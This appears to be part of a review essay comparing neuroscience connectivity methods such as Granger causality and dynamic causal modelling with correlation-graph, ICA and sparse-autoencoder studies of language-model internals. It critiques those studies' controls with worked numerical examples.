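Head movement and mixed voxels come from scanning. The identity between signed sums and the average, and the lower limit that forces triangles, follow from the definition of correlation alone, so they hold equally for brain regions, share prices and hidden dimensions. The effect of community size also requires the recorded units to fall into correlated groups of unequal size. This depends on the data, but it is common, and a researcher can create such groups by recording several near copies of the same unit.

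A high participation coefficient can also mislead in any system, because a unit whose activity sums two independent signals will correlate with both. Hidden dimensions are a particular concern because every earlier block adds to them. A weak unit can also score high by chance. If noise gives it one link to each of two communities, its participation coefficient is 0.5, the same as the connector's in the example.

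Signed sums have an extra problem in language models. More oxygen in the blood always raises the BOLD signal, so the sign of a correlation between brain regions has a fixed meaning. In a model with RMSNorm, a researcher can reverse the sign of any hidden dimension by negating the weights that write to it and read from it, without changing the outputs. Reversing 20 of the 40 units in the large group above lowers each one's sum from 20.5 to 0.5, below the small group's 3. Signed sums would then place the hubs in the small group, even though the model behaves identically. Absolute values avoid this problem but still give units in the larger group higher totals.

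## Effective connectivity methods tested on systems with known wiring

A correlation has no direction, so a correlation graph can't show which brain region influences which. To infer this from fMRI data, neuroscientists mostly use one of two methods. Granger causality relies on the order of events, while dynamic causal modelling (DCM) fits equations for the neural activity behind the signal. Nobody knows the true influences in a living human brain, so researchers have tested these methods on simulated brains, where they chose the connections. They have also studied two real systems with known wiring, a roundworm and a computer chip.

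### Granger causality

Clive Granger, an economist, proposed a test based on prediction. X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, describe how researchers apply it to brain scans. They first predict Y from its own earlier values, then add earlier values of X:

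$$Y(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_i\,Y(t-i)+e(t)$$

$$Y(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a'_i\,Y(t-i)+\sum_{i=1}^{p}b_i\,X(t-i)+e'(t)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the prediction errors. The strength of the influence is

$$F_{X\to Y}=\ln\frac{\text{var}(e)}{\text{var}(e')}$$

which is zero if X's past doesn't help. The researcher checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, then repeats the calculation with X and Y exchanged. In fMRI $p$ is usually 1, so the "past" is just the previous image, taken 0.7 to 3 seconds earlier.

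Suppose X is random noise with variance 1, and

$$Y(t)=a\,Y(t-1)+X(t-1)+\text{noise}$$

where the noise also has variance 1. Y's own past leaves an error with variance 2, and adding X's past reduces it to 1, so $F_{X\to Y}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Y's past doesn't help to predict X, so $F_{Y\to X}=0$. The method finds the right direction.

Blood flow makes the direction of influence much harder to infer from fMRI. In a 2013 discussion posted by the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack, Peter Bandettini estimated that veins cause delays of 1 to 4 seconds, while neurons cause delays of under 300 milliseconds. If the driving region has the slower blood response, its signal can arrive second, and Granger causality then gives the wrong direction. Bielczyk and colleagues cite a study in which the method mainly identified major arteries and veins as causal hubs, but they also cite one in which its results matched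 those from magnetoencephalography, which measures neural activity millisecond by millisecond.

Anil Seth, who works on Granger causality, replied in Poldrack's discussion that a slow blood response need not invalidate the method. Smoothing Y's signal affects both predictions of Y, and if the smoothing can be undone using past values alone, it changes both error variances by the same factor and leaves $F$ unchanged. But this requires little noise and images taken less than about 0.1 seconds apart, which is faster than ordinary scans. Seth also recommended comparing Granger causality between experimental conditions, because the effects of a region's blood vessels may then cancel out.

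### Dynamic causal modelling

Karl Friston and colleagues designed DCM specifically for brain imaging. Its basic version describes the neural activity $z$ of a few regions with the equations

$$\dot z=\Big(A+\sum_j u_jB_j\Big)z+Cu,\qquad y=g(z,\theta)+\text{noise}$$

The inputs $u$ come from the experiment, such as a moving pattern or an instruction to pay attention to it. $A$ contains the influence of each region on the others, $B_j$ contains the changes that input $j$ makes to those influences, and $C$ determines which regions receive inputs directly. The function $g$ uses a model of blood flow to convert neural activity into a BOLD signal $y$, and the model's parameters $\theta$ differ between regions. For example, a moving pattern might excite the visual cortex ($C$), the visual cortex might excite a parietal region ($A$), and attention might strengthen that connection ($B$).

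The researcher chooses the regions, usually ones that the task activated, and writes down candidate models that differ in which connections they allow. Software then fits each model and estimates its evidence, the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

$$p(y\mid m)=\int p(y\mid\theta,m)\,p(\theta\mid m)\,d\theta$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for all of model $m$'s parameters, including the connection strengths. A model with needless connections spreads its weight over many values that fit badly, so it scores lower than a simpler model that fits equally well. The integral usually has no exact solution. *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM* gives the approximation that the software maximises, called the negative free energy:

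$$F=\ln p(y\mid m)-\text{KL}\big[q(\theta),\,p(\theta\mid y,m)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the software's estimate of the parameters after seeing the data, and the KL term measures how far that estimate is from the exact answer. That distance is never negative, so $F$ can't exceed the true log evidence. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, a difference of 3 in $F$ favours the model with the higher $F$ by about 20 to 1.

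### The simulations of 2011

The best-known test is by Stephen Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Network modelling methods for FMRI*. They chose the connections and used DCM's equations to generate the scans. They simulated 28 conditions with 50 artificial people each, and the networks in the first four had 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions. Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019) summarise the standard settings in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*. Connection strengths averaged 0.5, and a ten-minute scan had 200 images. A region lagged behind its inputs by about 50 milliseconds, and the blood response's delay had a standard deviation of half a second across regions.

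When the data were good, several methods were accurate at finding which regions were connected, including partial correlation, its regularised versions and Bayes nets, which search for a graph that fits the pattern of independences in the data. Methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, did very poorly. *Initial validation for the estimation of resting-state fMRI effective connectivity* (2016) later ran Granger causality on the first four simulations, and its average accuracy fell from 0.44 with 5 regions to 0.13 with 50.

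The direction of a connection was harder to detect than its existence. The most successful method for finding direction was Patel's tau, which compares how often region X is active when region Y is active with how often Y is active when X is active. Smith's team called it reasonably successful, but it didn't succeed on every network. On the simulation with 50 regions, *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reported a score of 0.55 for it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A new method scored 0.95, though it uses equations much like those that generated the data.

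The settings show why timing is a poor guide to which region drives the other. If each region's blood delay has a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the difference between two regions' delays has a standard deviation of about 0.71 seconds. With normally distributed delays and a neural lag of 50 milliseconds, the driving region's signal would peak first only about 53% of the time.

Badly drawn regions did the most damage. Smith's team warned against relying on regions taken from anatomical atlases, which may mix signals from areas with different functions. A small example shows how much harm this can do. In a chain X → Z → Y, let all three signals have variance 1 and let each link give a correlation of 0.8. Now draw the boundaries of X and Y so badly that each region's signal is 80% its own and 20% the other's. The partial correlations become:

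| Pair | Correct regions | Mixed regions |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z (connected) | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Z and Y (connected) | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| X and Y (not connected) | 0 | 0.47 |

The false link is now stronger than the two real ones. More data wouldn't help, because these are the exact values.

### Were the simulations fair?

In Poldrack's discussion, one of the researchers who brought Granger causality to fMRI objected that DCM's equations contain no transmission delays, so methods that look for delayed influence would correctly find nothing. This is only partly right, because a simulated region responds gradually and so still lags behind its inputs. Smith's team chose a lag near the upper end of the realistic range to give these methods a fair chance. With three seconds between images, a transmission delay of a few tens of milliseconds would have been almost as hard to detect.

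*Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI* (Smith, Chen and colleagues, 2013), by a different team led by Jason Smith, made a broader version of the objection, that a method's failure is trivial if the simulated data lack the kind of interaction it is meant to detect. The team generated data from an equation that covers DCM, autoregressive models like those behind Granger causality, and a third method that switches between linear models. All three did better than chance, and the third was the most accurate. Jason Smith had helped to develop it, and the data fitted its assumptions by design, so its success is little evidence of how well it would work on real brains.

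Other researchers inferred the direction of influence from the shape of the signals' distributions. Let X and $e$ be independent coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and let $Y=X+e$. Predicting Y from X leaves the error $e$, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is $Y/2$, and its error is zero when Y is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This error depends on Y, which suggests that X causes Y rather than the reverse. The method wouldn't work with normally distributed signals, because the errors would be independent in both directions.

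Smith's team had tested one such method, LiNGAM, but at a disadvantage. LiNGAM needs data that depart from a normal distribution, and Sanchez-Romero and colleagues explain that the filtering in 2011 removed some of that departure. FMRIB, the Oxford imaging centre where Smith worked, also issued a correction after finding a filtering error in two of the simulations. It reported that when the simulations were rerun, LiNGAM and Patel's tau identified the direction of connections somewhat better and the main results held.

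Sanchez-Romero's team tested newer methods on networks with feedback, which only 2 of the original 28 conditions had. Averaged over all their simulations, several methods were right about more than 80% of the directed connections they reported, and two new methods also found more than 80% of the directed connections that existed. So fMRI-like data can contain usable information about the direction of connections. But each analysis combined ten simulated scans into 5,000 images, 25 times as many as in a standard 2011 scan, and the data included every region.

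A more recent benchmark, in *SCDM* (2026), simulates 100 cortical regions with nonlinear dynamics and a model of the blood response. One version hides four of the regions. Correlation with earlier values finds some of the true connections, but a linear autoregressive model, the kind that Granger causality uses, performs close to chance. Results like these depend heavily on how the data are simulated. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who called for a public competition between methods in Poldrack's discussion, warned that each method may do best when its own model resembles the one that generated the data.

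### The dispute over dynamic causal modelling

In 2012, Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues criticised DCM for the enormous number of possible models, the way researchers choose between them and the lack of validation.

The first objection is easy to check. $N$ regions have $N(N-1)$ possible directed connections and therefore $2^{N(N-1)}$ possible wiring patterns. Four regions have 4,096 possible patterns and six have about a billion, not counting the ways a task could change each connection. A study of Parkinson's disease, *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, compared 48 models.

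DCM's developers had ways to handle large numbers of models. *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models* (Penny, Stephan and colleagues, 2010) recommended comparing groups of models, such as all those with a connection from X to Y, because choosing one winner from many candidates is unreliable. *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models* (Rosa, Friston and Penny, 2012) examined a shortcut that fits only the largest model and uses it to calculate the evidence for all smaller ones. This makes a large search possible, but the search will still select the wrong models if the evidence favours them.

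Lohmann's team argued that it can. Tal Yarkoni, a psychologist who took part in Poldrack's discussion, took their simulations to show that DCM couldn't reliably tell plausible families of models from wildly implausible ones. Micah Allen, who used DCM, replied that the critics had misunderstood the shortcut and the purpose of model selection. He said DCM tests hypotheses that the researcher has already justified, so an implausible model shouldn't be among the candidates. Yarkoni answered that a method that can't reject implausible models is unlikely to distinguish between two plausible ones, which should be harder. His argument is strong if the simulations were sound, which Allen disputed.

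They also disagreed about models that fit badly. In *Model selection and gobbledygook* (2013), their reply to Lohmann's team, Friston and colleagues pointed out in a passage that Allen quoted that a good model of pure noise should find no signal, so a model can fit poorly and still have high evidence. Poldrack agreed with the mathematics but thought it wrong to accept a model that explains 0.1% of the variance just because it beats another. Suppose one model explains 2% of the variance in 500 independent measurements and another explains 0.5%. If they are equally complex, the evidence favours the first by about 45 to 1, even though neither explains much. DCM users can guard against this by checking the variance explained and by adding a model with no connections to the comparison.

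Model evidence also can't be used to detect a missing region. Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2010) note in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* that researchers can't use it to compare fMRI models with different regions. Adding a region changes the data as well as the model, so the two models' evidence values are calculated from different data.

DCM's model of blood flow can also cause errors. Daniel Handwerker reported in Poldrack's discussion that a modest difference in how far the signal dips after its peak could reverse the direction of influence that DCM estimates. Allen replied that users can substitute another blood-flow model and compare the evidence, but this works only if an accurate model exists for the regions being studied.

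In the Parkinson's study, the method selected the same model when healthy people were scanned again on another day. This repeatability can't show that the model is correct, because a person's blood vessels also stay much the same from day to day, so any errors they cause could repeat too.

*Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (2008) offers more direct evidence from rats with inherited epilepsy, using electrodes inside the brain to show where seizures started and spread. Marta Garrido, a DCM user, cited it in the discussion as a success for DCM and a failure for Granger causality. The developer of Granger mapping replied that once the team removed the estimated blood response, Granger causality matched the electrodes perfectly and did better than DCM. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* later analysed three regions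 in these rats and reported that, after this correction, both methods gave the right directions for the rats as a group. Patel's tau, the best method for direction in 2011, was no better than chance with or without the correction. The rat results therefore support modelling the blood response more than they support choosing DCM over Granger causality.

### The dispute over Granger causality

Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon raised a statistical and a conceptual problem in 2017. The statistical problem arises when researchers fit the two predictions separately. Even if a model of X and Y together needs only one step of the past, a model of Y alone may need infinitely many. Including too few steps can bias the result, because X's past then seems to explain the leftover error, while including many can make the result very noisy, since the model has more coefficients and estimates them poorly.

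Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that researchers could already solve the problem by fitting only the full model and calculating from it how well Y's past alone would predict Y. In 2013, Seth had announced software that avoids the separate fits. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the critics' simulations with an updated method and found that it reduced or removed the problems. They called the older version outdated but acknowledged that researchers still used it, so the criticism remains relevant to studies that used that version.

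The conceptual problem doesn't depend on how researchers estimate $F$. In the earlier example, the Granger causality $F_{X\to Y}$ is 0.69 whatever the value of $a$, the share of Y's activity that persists from one moment to the next, because Y's own past already accounts for that persistence. But the effect of X on Y does depend on $a$. Raising X by one unit at a single moment raises Y by one unit once if $a=0$, while if $a=0.95$ the rise fades slowly and adds up to 20 units over time. Stokes and Purdon argued that many neuroscientists ask questions that can't be answered with a measure that leaves out the receiver's dynamics.

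Barnett, Barrett and Seth replied that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding, because Granger causality measures directed functional connectivity rather than the mechanism. They are right about the mathematics, and the same property explains why $F$ can persist after blood flow smooths the signal. But they concede that a large $F$ doesn't mean that changing X would have a large effect on Y. Faes and colleagues agreed that the name "causality" was unfortunate.

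Granger causality can also miss connections in biological circuits. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses research in which the method failed because of the mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working when its properties change.

### Complete recordings of strongly connected networks

Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed in 2020 that inferring connections from neural activity can fail even with unlimited recordings of every neuron. They tested inference methods on simulated recurrent networks, in which neurons influence one another in loops. When the connections were strong, even sophisticated methods tended to report links between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. The cause was a mismatch between the model used for inference and the way the network worked, and some mismatch is inevitable with a real brain.

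A small mismatch can matter a great deal when correlations are high. Let a recorded neuron A, with a normal distribution and variance 1, drive two others that aren't connected to each other:

$$B=A+0.1(A^2-1)+e_B,\qquad C=A+0.1(A^2-1)+e_C$$

The squared term makes the response slightly curved, and a linear method doesn't remove that curvature from B or C. If the noise terms have variance 1, B and C correlate at 0.50, and their partial correlation given A is only 0.02. If the noise variance is 0.02, the correlation is 0.98 and the partial correlation is 0.50. The method misses the same curvature in both cases, but with less noise this produces a strong false link between B and C.

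Das and Fiete suggested recording a circuit while a simple input suppresses its activity and pushes it far from its usual state, which breaks up some of the correlations. This is an intervention, but it doesn't require control over individual neurons.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons

Researchers can compare wiring, stimulation and spontaneous activity in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues published an atlas of its neural signals in 2023. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, while recording the responses of the others with a fluorescent calcium marker. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons and describes the strength, sign and timing of the responses.

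The responses differed from what models based on the wiring diagram predicted. Part of the difference came from chemical signals that neurons release outside their synapses, which the diagram doesn't show. Some neurons responded in less than a second to neurons they weren't directly connected to. Many of these responses disappeared in mutant worms that couldn't release the chemicals normally.

The team also tried to predict which neurons are correlated when nobody stimulates the worm, and the atlas gave better predictions than anatomy did. Spontaneous correlations therefore reflect how signals travel, and the wiring diagram is not always the best standard for judging them. But the team predicted correlations from influences, and inferring influences from correlations is harder.

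A response in the atlas also doesn't necessarily indicate a direct connection, since activating one neuron can affect another through intermediate neurons. The atlas is therefore more useful for predicting the effect of stimulation than for finding out how the circuit produces it.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and studied it as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip completely, and the researchers could record and change every one of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

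Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped one or two games. A researcher might call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it does nothing specific to that game. It might help with a kind of addition that the other games don't need when they start. Disabling the transistor correctly shows that the game depends on it, but naming the transistor after the game is a poor description of what it does.

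Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality to the summed activity of parts of the chip. They found influences from the circuits that decode instructions to those that store the processor's status, which broadly matches the design. But this result doesn't explain what the signals mean or how the chip turns an instruction into an action.

The comparison between the chip and a brain is limited, partly because engineers designed the chip with little redundancy. Losing one transistor often stops the whole chip, whereas a brain usually survives the loss of a neuron. Language models resemble brains in this respect because training often spreads a function over many units. Even so, the experiment shows that complete recordings, a complete wiring diagram and precise lesions can leave a system unexplained.

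### Testing the methods on language models

Nobody needs Granger causality or DCM to find a language model's wiring, because its files contain every weight. This makes language models useful for testing such methods, and a researcher can construct a case in which Granger causality must fail. Suppose that an earlier layer contains a signal $u_t$ that varies independently from token to token. One hidden dimension in a later layer's output copies it, and an attention block gives another the previous token's value:

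$$A_t=u_t,\qquad B_t=u_{t-1}$$

A's past predicts B perfectly and B's own past doesn't help, so Granger causality from A to B is infinite. But A doesn't influence B, because both come from the earlier layer. Any direct influence the method reports from one token to the next within a single layer's output is false. Recording $u$ as well wouldn't help, because A is an exact copy of it.

Badly chosen units can distort analyses of AI models, as badly drawn regions do in brain studies. The researcher chooses hidden dimensions, MLP neurons or combinations of them instead of anatomical regions. In the chain example, X and Y could be two signals inside a model, and the mixed regions could be two hidden dimensions that each carry some of both. The partial correlations would be the same, including the false link of 0.47. Exact recordings prevent measurement noise, but the researcher still has to decide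 which units to use.

The choice of candidates matters just as much when researchers compare simplified causal models of a language model. Suppose that two independent signals, A and B, each with variance 1, affect an output with variance 1:

$$\text{output}=0.6A+0.5B+\text{other influences}$$

One candidate contains only A and explains 36% of the variance, while the other contains only B and explains 25%. With 500 independent texts and equally complex candidates, the evidence favours the first by more than $10^{17}$ to 1, even though B matters nearly as much as A. A candidate with both signals would easily beat either one, but the researcher would have to think of including it. The researcher could detect B's influence without any list of candidates by setting B to zero and watching the output change.

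## Correlation graphs of language models

Several teams have drawn correlation graphs of language models, and some report hubs and networks like those in the brain. They have also disabled the units they identified from their graphs, which brain researchers can rarely do. Zheng and colleagues posted the most extensive of these studies in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

### Predicting perplexity from a graph

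Zheng and colleagues correlated the hidden dimensions of a layer across the tokens of each text, using about 10,000 web texts per model. They then trained two probes to predict the model's perplexity on a text from its correlation matrix. The first is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, and the second is a small neural network. They trained both on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each probe explained.

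| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, network | Correlations, linear | Correlations, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

With only 1% of the links, R² was still above 0.6. The method also worked on thinned-out graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The probes hadn't seen the test texts, so they had learned something general. Zheng's team concluded that the correlations contain far more information about performance than the activations do. That can't be literally true, because the correlations are calculated from the activations. The experiment compares two summaries of the same activations. For GPT-2, there are about 295,000 distinct correlations, whereas a list of average activations has only 768 numbers and leaves out all variation within the text.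 The team used such averages when predicting the dates of artworks and the locations of places, where the correlations outperformed the averages by less (R² of 0.43 to 0.71, against 0.29 to 0.64). They don't say how they summarised the activations for perplexity. A fairer comparison would at least give the activation probe each dimension's variance.

Text length could also help the probe. The texts ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and early tokens are harder to predict because the model has little context. Suppose the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) is 4.5 over the first 100 tokens of any text and 3 after that. A 256-token text then has a perplexity of about 36 and a 1,024-token text about 23, although neither is harder than the other. The graph can reflect the length, because a spike at the first token produces stronger correlations in a short text than in a long one.

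Length alone is unlikely to produce an R² of 0.9, since texts of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. But topic, style and repetition also affect both the correlations and the perplexity. Zheng's team doesn't report how well such properties predict perplexity without the graph.

Another of their experiments suggests that the text largely determines the graph. The team trained probes to recognise when two graphs came from the same text. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect probe 100. The probes scored 97 to 99 when both graphs came from the same model, and still scored 87 to 92 when they came from models in different families, such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The text is a common input to all the units of a model, and in this experiment it was shared by two separate models as well.

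A model's output probabilities give its perplexity exactly, so predicting it from a correlation graph is interesting mainly for what the prediction suggests about the model's internal organisation. That inference depends on ruling out simpler explanations.

### Hubs that appear in every text

Zheng and colleagues also looked for a stable core like the brain's default mode network. For each of two Qwen2.5 models, they averaged the correlation tables over many texts and picked the 50 dimensions with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every text. The smaller model has 896 dimensions per layer, so two random sets of 50 would share about three.

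Chance can't explain that overlap, but the first token might. The team's formula includes it, and they don't mention leaving it out. Suppose dimension $i$ equals $a_i$ at the first token and otherwise varies independently with variance 1. Over $T$ tokens,

$$r_{ij}\approx s_i s_j,\qquad s_i=\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{a_i^2+T}}$$

If a dimension's degree is the summed size of its correlations, it is roughly proportional to the size of $s_i$. In a text of 600 tokens, $s_i$ is 0.90 for $a_i=50$ and 0.20 for $a_i=5$, so the first dimension has about 4.5 times the degree of the second. Ranking dimensions by degree amounts to ranking them by the size of their values at one token. In models with massive activations, the largest of these values hardly change from text to text, so the same hubs could appear in every text even if the dimensions were unrelated at all other tokens. Recomputing the hubs without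 the first token would show whether this happened.

The team then tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while setting 1% of the dimensions in a middle layer to zero at every token. Zeroing random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing the dimensions with the highest degree lowered accuracy by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest.

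The effect is very large, but its growth with model size may mean little. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the percentages are relative to each model's original accuracy, drops of 45% and 70% would reduce models that started at 46% and 83% to guessing. All five models may have stopped working, with the larger ones losing more because they started with higher accuracy.

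Comparing hubs with the most active dimensions is a better control than most studies of this kind have, because large values may matter whatever they correlate with. How good the control is depends on how the team measured activity, which they don't explain. A dimension that equals 100 at the first token and stays near zero afterwards averages about 0.1 over 1,000 tokens. It would rank low by average activity and high by degree, so the two rankings could differ even if hubs are important because of one huge value. A matched control would use dimensions with equally large peaks but low degree.

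Zeroing is also a drastic change for a unit whose normal value is far from zero. Work on massive activations in LLaMA2-7B showed that a model's performance can depend on a value being large without depending on how it varies. If the hubs in Qwen2.5 are similar, setting each to its average value at each position in a text should barely reduce accuracy.

The same paper names one dimension a "STEM neuron". Fixing it at various values changed answers to science and mathematics questions at 3.57 times the rate for social-science questions. The researchers found it by searching through the dimensions, and they don't report testing it on new questions. As with the transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong, the intervention shows a selective effect but not what the dimension does. It might affect how the model handles numbers or symbols.

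*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) extends these within-layer graphs to models that process images as well as text.

### Units that matter and links that matter

Zeroing hubs damages models, which is causal evidence that the hubs matter. Zheng and colleagues regard the damage as causal evidence that models use their topology, but zeroing a unit removes both its contribution to later layers and all its correlations, so the experiment can't show which loss caused the damage. Hidden dimensions in the same layer's output don't directly affect each other, so a correlation between two of them can matter only if a later layer responds to their combination.

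Suppose A and B are each 1 or −1 equally often, and they agree on 90% of tokens, which gives a correlation of 0.8. One model outputs A. Another outputs the product AB, which is 1 when the two agree and −1 when they don't. Only the second model uses the relationship between A and B, but the recordings of A and B are the same in both models, and zeroing A sets the output to zero in both.

Activation patching can distinguish the two models. The researcher first replaces A and B with their values from another randomly chosen token, which keeps their usual relationship, and then takes each value from a different token, which breaks it.

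| Share of outputs that stay the same | Output is A | Output is AB |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both from one other token | 50% | 82% |
| A and B from two different tokens | 50% | 50% |

If breaking the relationship between two units harms the model's performance more than replacing both units' values together, the model uses the relationship. Each unit takes the same range of values in both tests, so unusual values can't explain the difference. They could explain the damage from zeroing the units, because zero may fall outside a unit's usual range.

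High degree could still be a useful guide to which units matter. When Zheng and colleagues zeroed the lowest-degree quarter of the dimensions in a middle layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy stayed above 51%. Accuracy was only 30% when they used Wanda, an established pruning method based partly on activations, to choose the same number of dimensions. Someone who wants a smaller model can use the ranking if it works, even without knowing why it does.

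### Networks from independent component analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of units instead of single hubs. They recorded the output of every feed-forward block in a model, so their "neurons" are the amounts each block adds to each hidden dimension, not the MLP neurons inside the block. GPT-2 has 12 blocks and 768 dimensions, which gives 9,216 units.

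They applied independent component analysis to a large set of texts and extracted ten components to use as templates. A component's network consists of the units with the largest weights in that component. They then extracted ten components from each of many other texts and counted how many resembled a template. The texts were news, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. Their counts add up to the following totals.

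| Model | Matches, all kinds of text | Templates with at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,716 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 648 | 9 of 10 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 19 | 5 of 10 |

The team counted two networks as a match if the units they shared made up more than 0.2 of all the units in either or both. Two networks of equal size pass this threshold if they share more than a third of their units. The team based the threshold on experience in brain imaging, where networks that overlap this much look reasonably similar to the eye.

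The paper gives no estimate of how often networks would match by chance. If all units were equally likely to appear in a network, two random networks of 37 units in GPT-2 would almost never share a third of their units. But if every network's members came from the same 100 highly active units, two random sets of 37 would share 13.7 units on average, an overlap of 0.23, so a typical pair would match. GPT-2's many matches could therefore mean that it has stable networks, or only that the same units are very active in most texts.

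The method does favour active units. If $a_{ik}$ is the weight of component $k$ in unit $i$ and every component has variance 1, then

$$\text{var}(x_i)=\sum_k a_{ik}^2$$

A unit can have a large weight $a_{ik}$ only if its own variance is large. Liu's team doesn't mention scaling all units to equal variance first, which would remove the advantage of high-variance units. They also don't mention leaving out the first token.

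They explain the lack of matches in ChatGLM by suggesting that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. That is possible, and they could have tested it by repeating the comparison with more components. They extracted up to 512 for another experiment but give no match counts for them. The evidence for networks that recur across texts is good in GPT-2, mixed in Qwen and almost absent in ChatGLM.

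The team also masked the networks by switching off their units. In GPT-2, the ten networks together contained less than 2% of the units. The table shows accuracy on four of the eight tests.

| Test | Unmasked | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92% | 91% | 54% |
| Topic of news articles | 86% | 85% | 56% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 87% | 86% | 68% |
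| Whether two sentences mean the same | 79% | 79% | 74% |

On news articles, masking the networks one at a time lowered accuracy by about two points or less for six of the ten, but masking one network of 36 units lowered it from 86% to 57%. Two other networks had 15 units each. Accuracy was 85% with one of them masked and 68% with the other masked.

The random control masks far more units than the networks contain, but it doesn't match the network units' activity. The network units have high variance because of how the method selects them, while most randomly chosen units don't. Masking equally variable units from outside the networks would test whether network membership matters beyond high variance.

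In Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, masking all ten networks reduced most scores to zero or close to it. Since guessing would get about half of the film reviews right, the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The paper has no table of random controls for these two models, only one example in which ChatGLM wrote a good summary of a news article with 15% of its units masked at random. Masking ChatGLM's networks one at a time on the same article often produced gibberish. But ChatGLM wrote a readable summary when its largest network, with 4,016 units, was masked, and only a fragment when a network with 1,795 units was masked.

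ChatGLM's networks hardly ever recurred in other texts, yet masking them destroyed its performance. Units can therefore be essential without forming a stable network, so the damage from masking isn't evidence for recurring networks in GPT-2 or Qwen either.

In a further test, the team masked every unit outside the networks and concluded that about 10% of units are enough for acceptable performance. They didn't compare this with keeping the same number of highly active units. One of the tests, judging whether sentences are grammatical, also couldn't have detected much damage. Qwen and ChatGLM both scored exactly 69.13% on it with 64, 128, 256 and 512 components, probably because both models gave the same answer to every question.

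### Sparse autoencoder features as nodes

Hidden dimensions are a questionable choice of node because each can carry many signals. A sparse autoencoder offers an alternative. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_i f_i d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are called features, and each coefficient $f_i$ measures how active its feature is at a token. Most coefficients are zero at any given token, and researchers can often describe what the active features respond to, such as code or a particular country.

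Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 features in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They divided 50,000 documents into blocks of up to 256 tokens and recorded which features were active together in a block. They used these co-occurrences to group the features into "lobes", by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

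The team tested whether the lobes are related to the directions of the features. Features in the same lobe pointed in similar directions far more than they did after random relabelling, by 954 standard deviations on one measure, so the lobes are not a statistical accident. But the lobes closely follow the type of document, and features that respond to code will be active together whenever a document contains code.

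Suppose two features are each active in half of the blocks of code, independently of each other, and never in prose. Li's team preferred to measure links with the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation for yes-or-no data. For these two features, phi is 0.33 if half of all blocks are code and 0.47 if a tenth are, so the strength of the link depends on which documents the researcher chooses. The team didn't intervene on the lobes, which leaves open whether a lobe does anything as a unit.

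*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) starts from this dependence on text. It filters out features from outside a textbook's subject, then links those that appear together in the book's sentences, paragraphs or chapters. It presents the resulting graph as showing what a concept tends to appear with in the text, which co-occurrence is well suited to measure.

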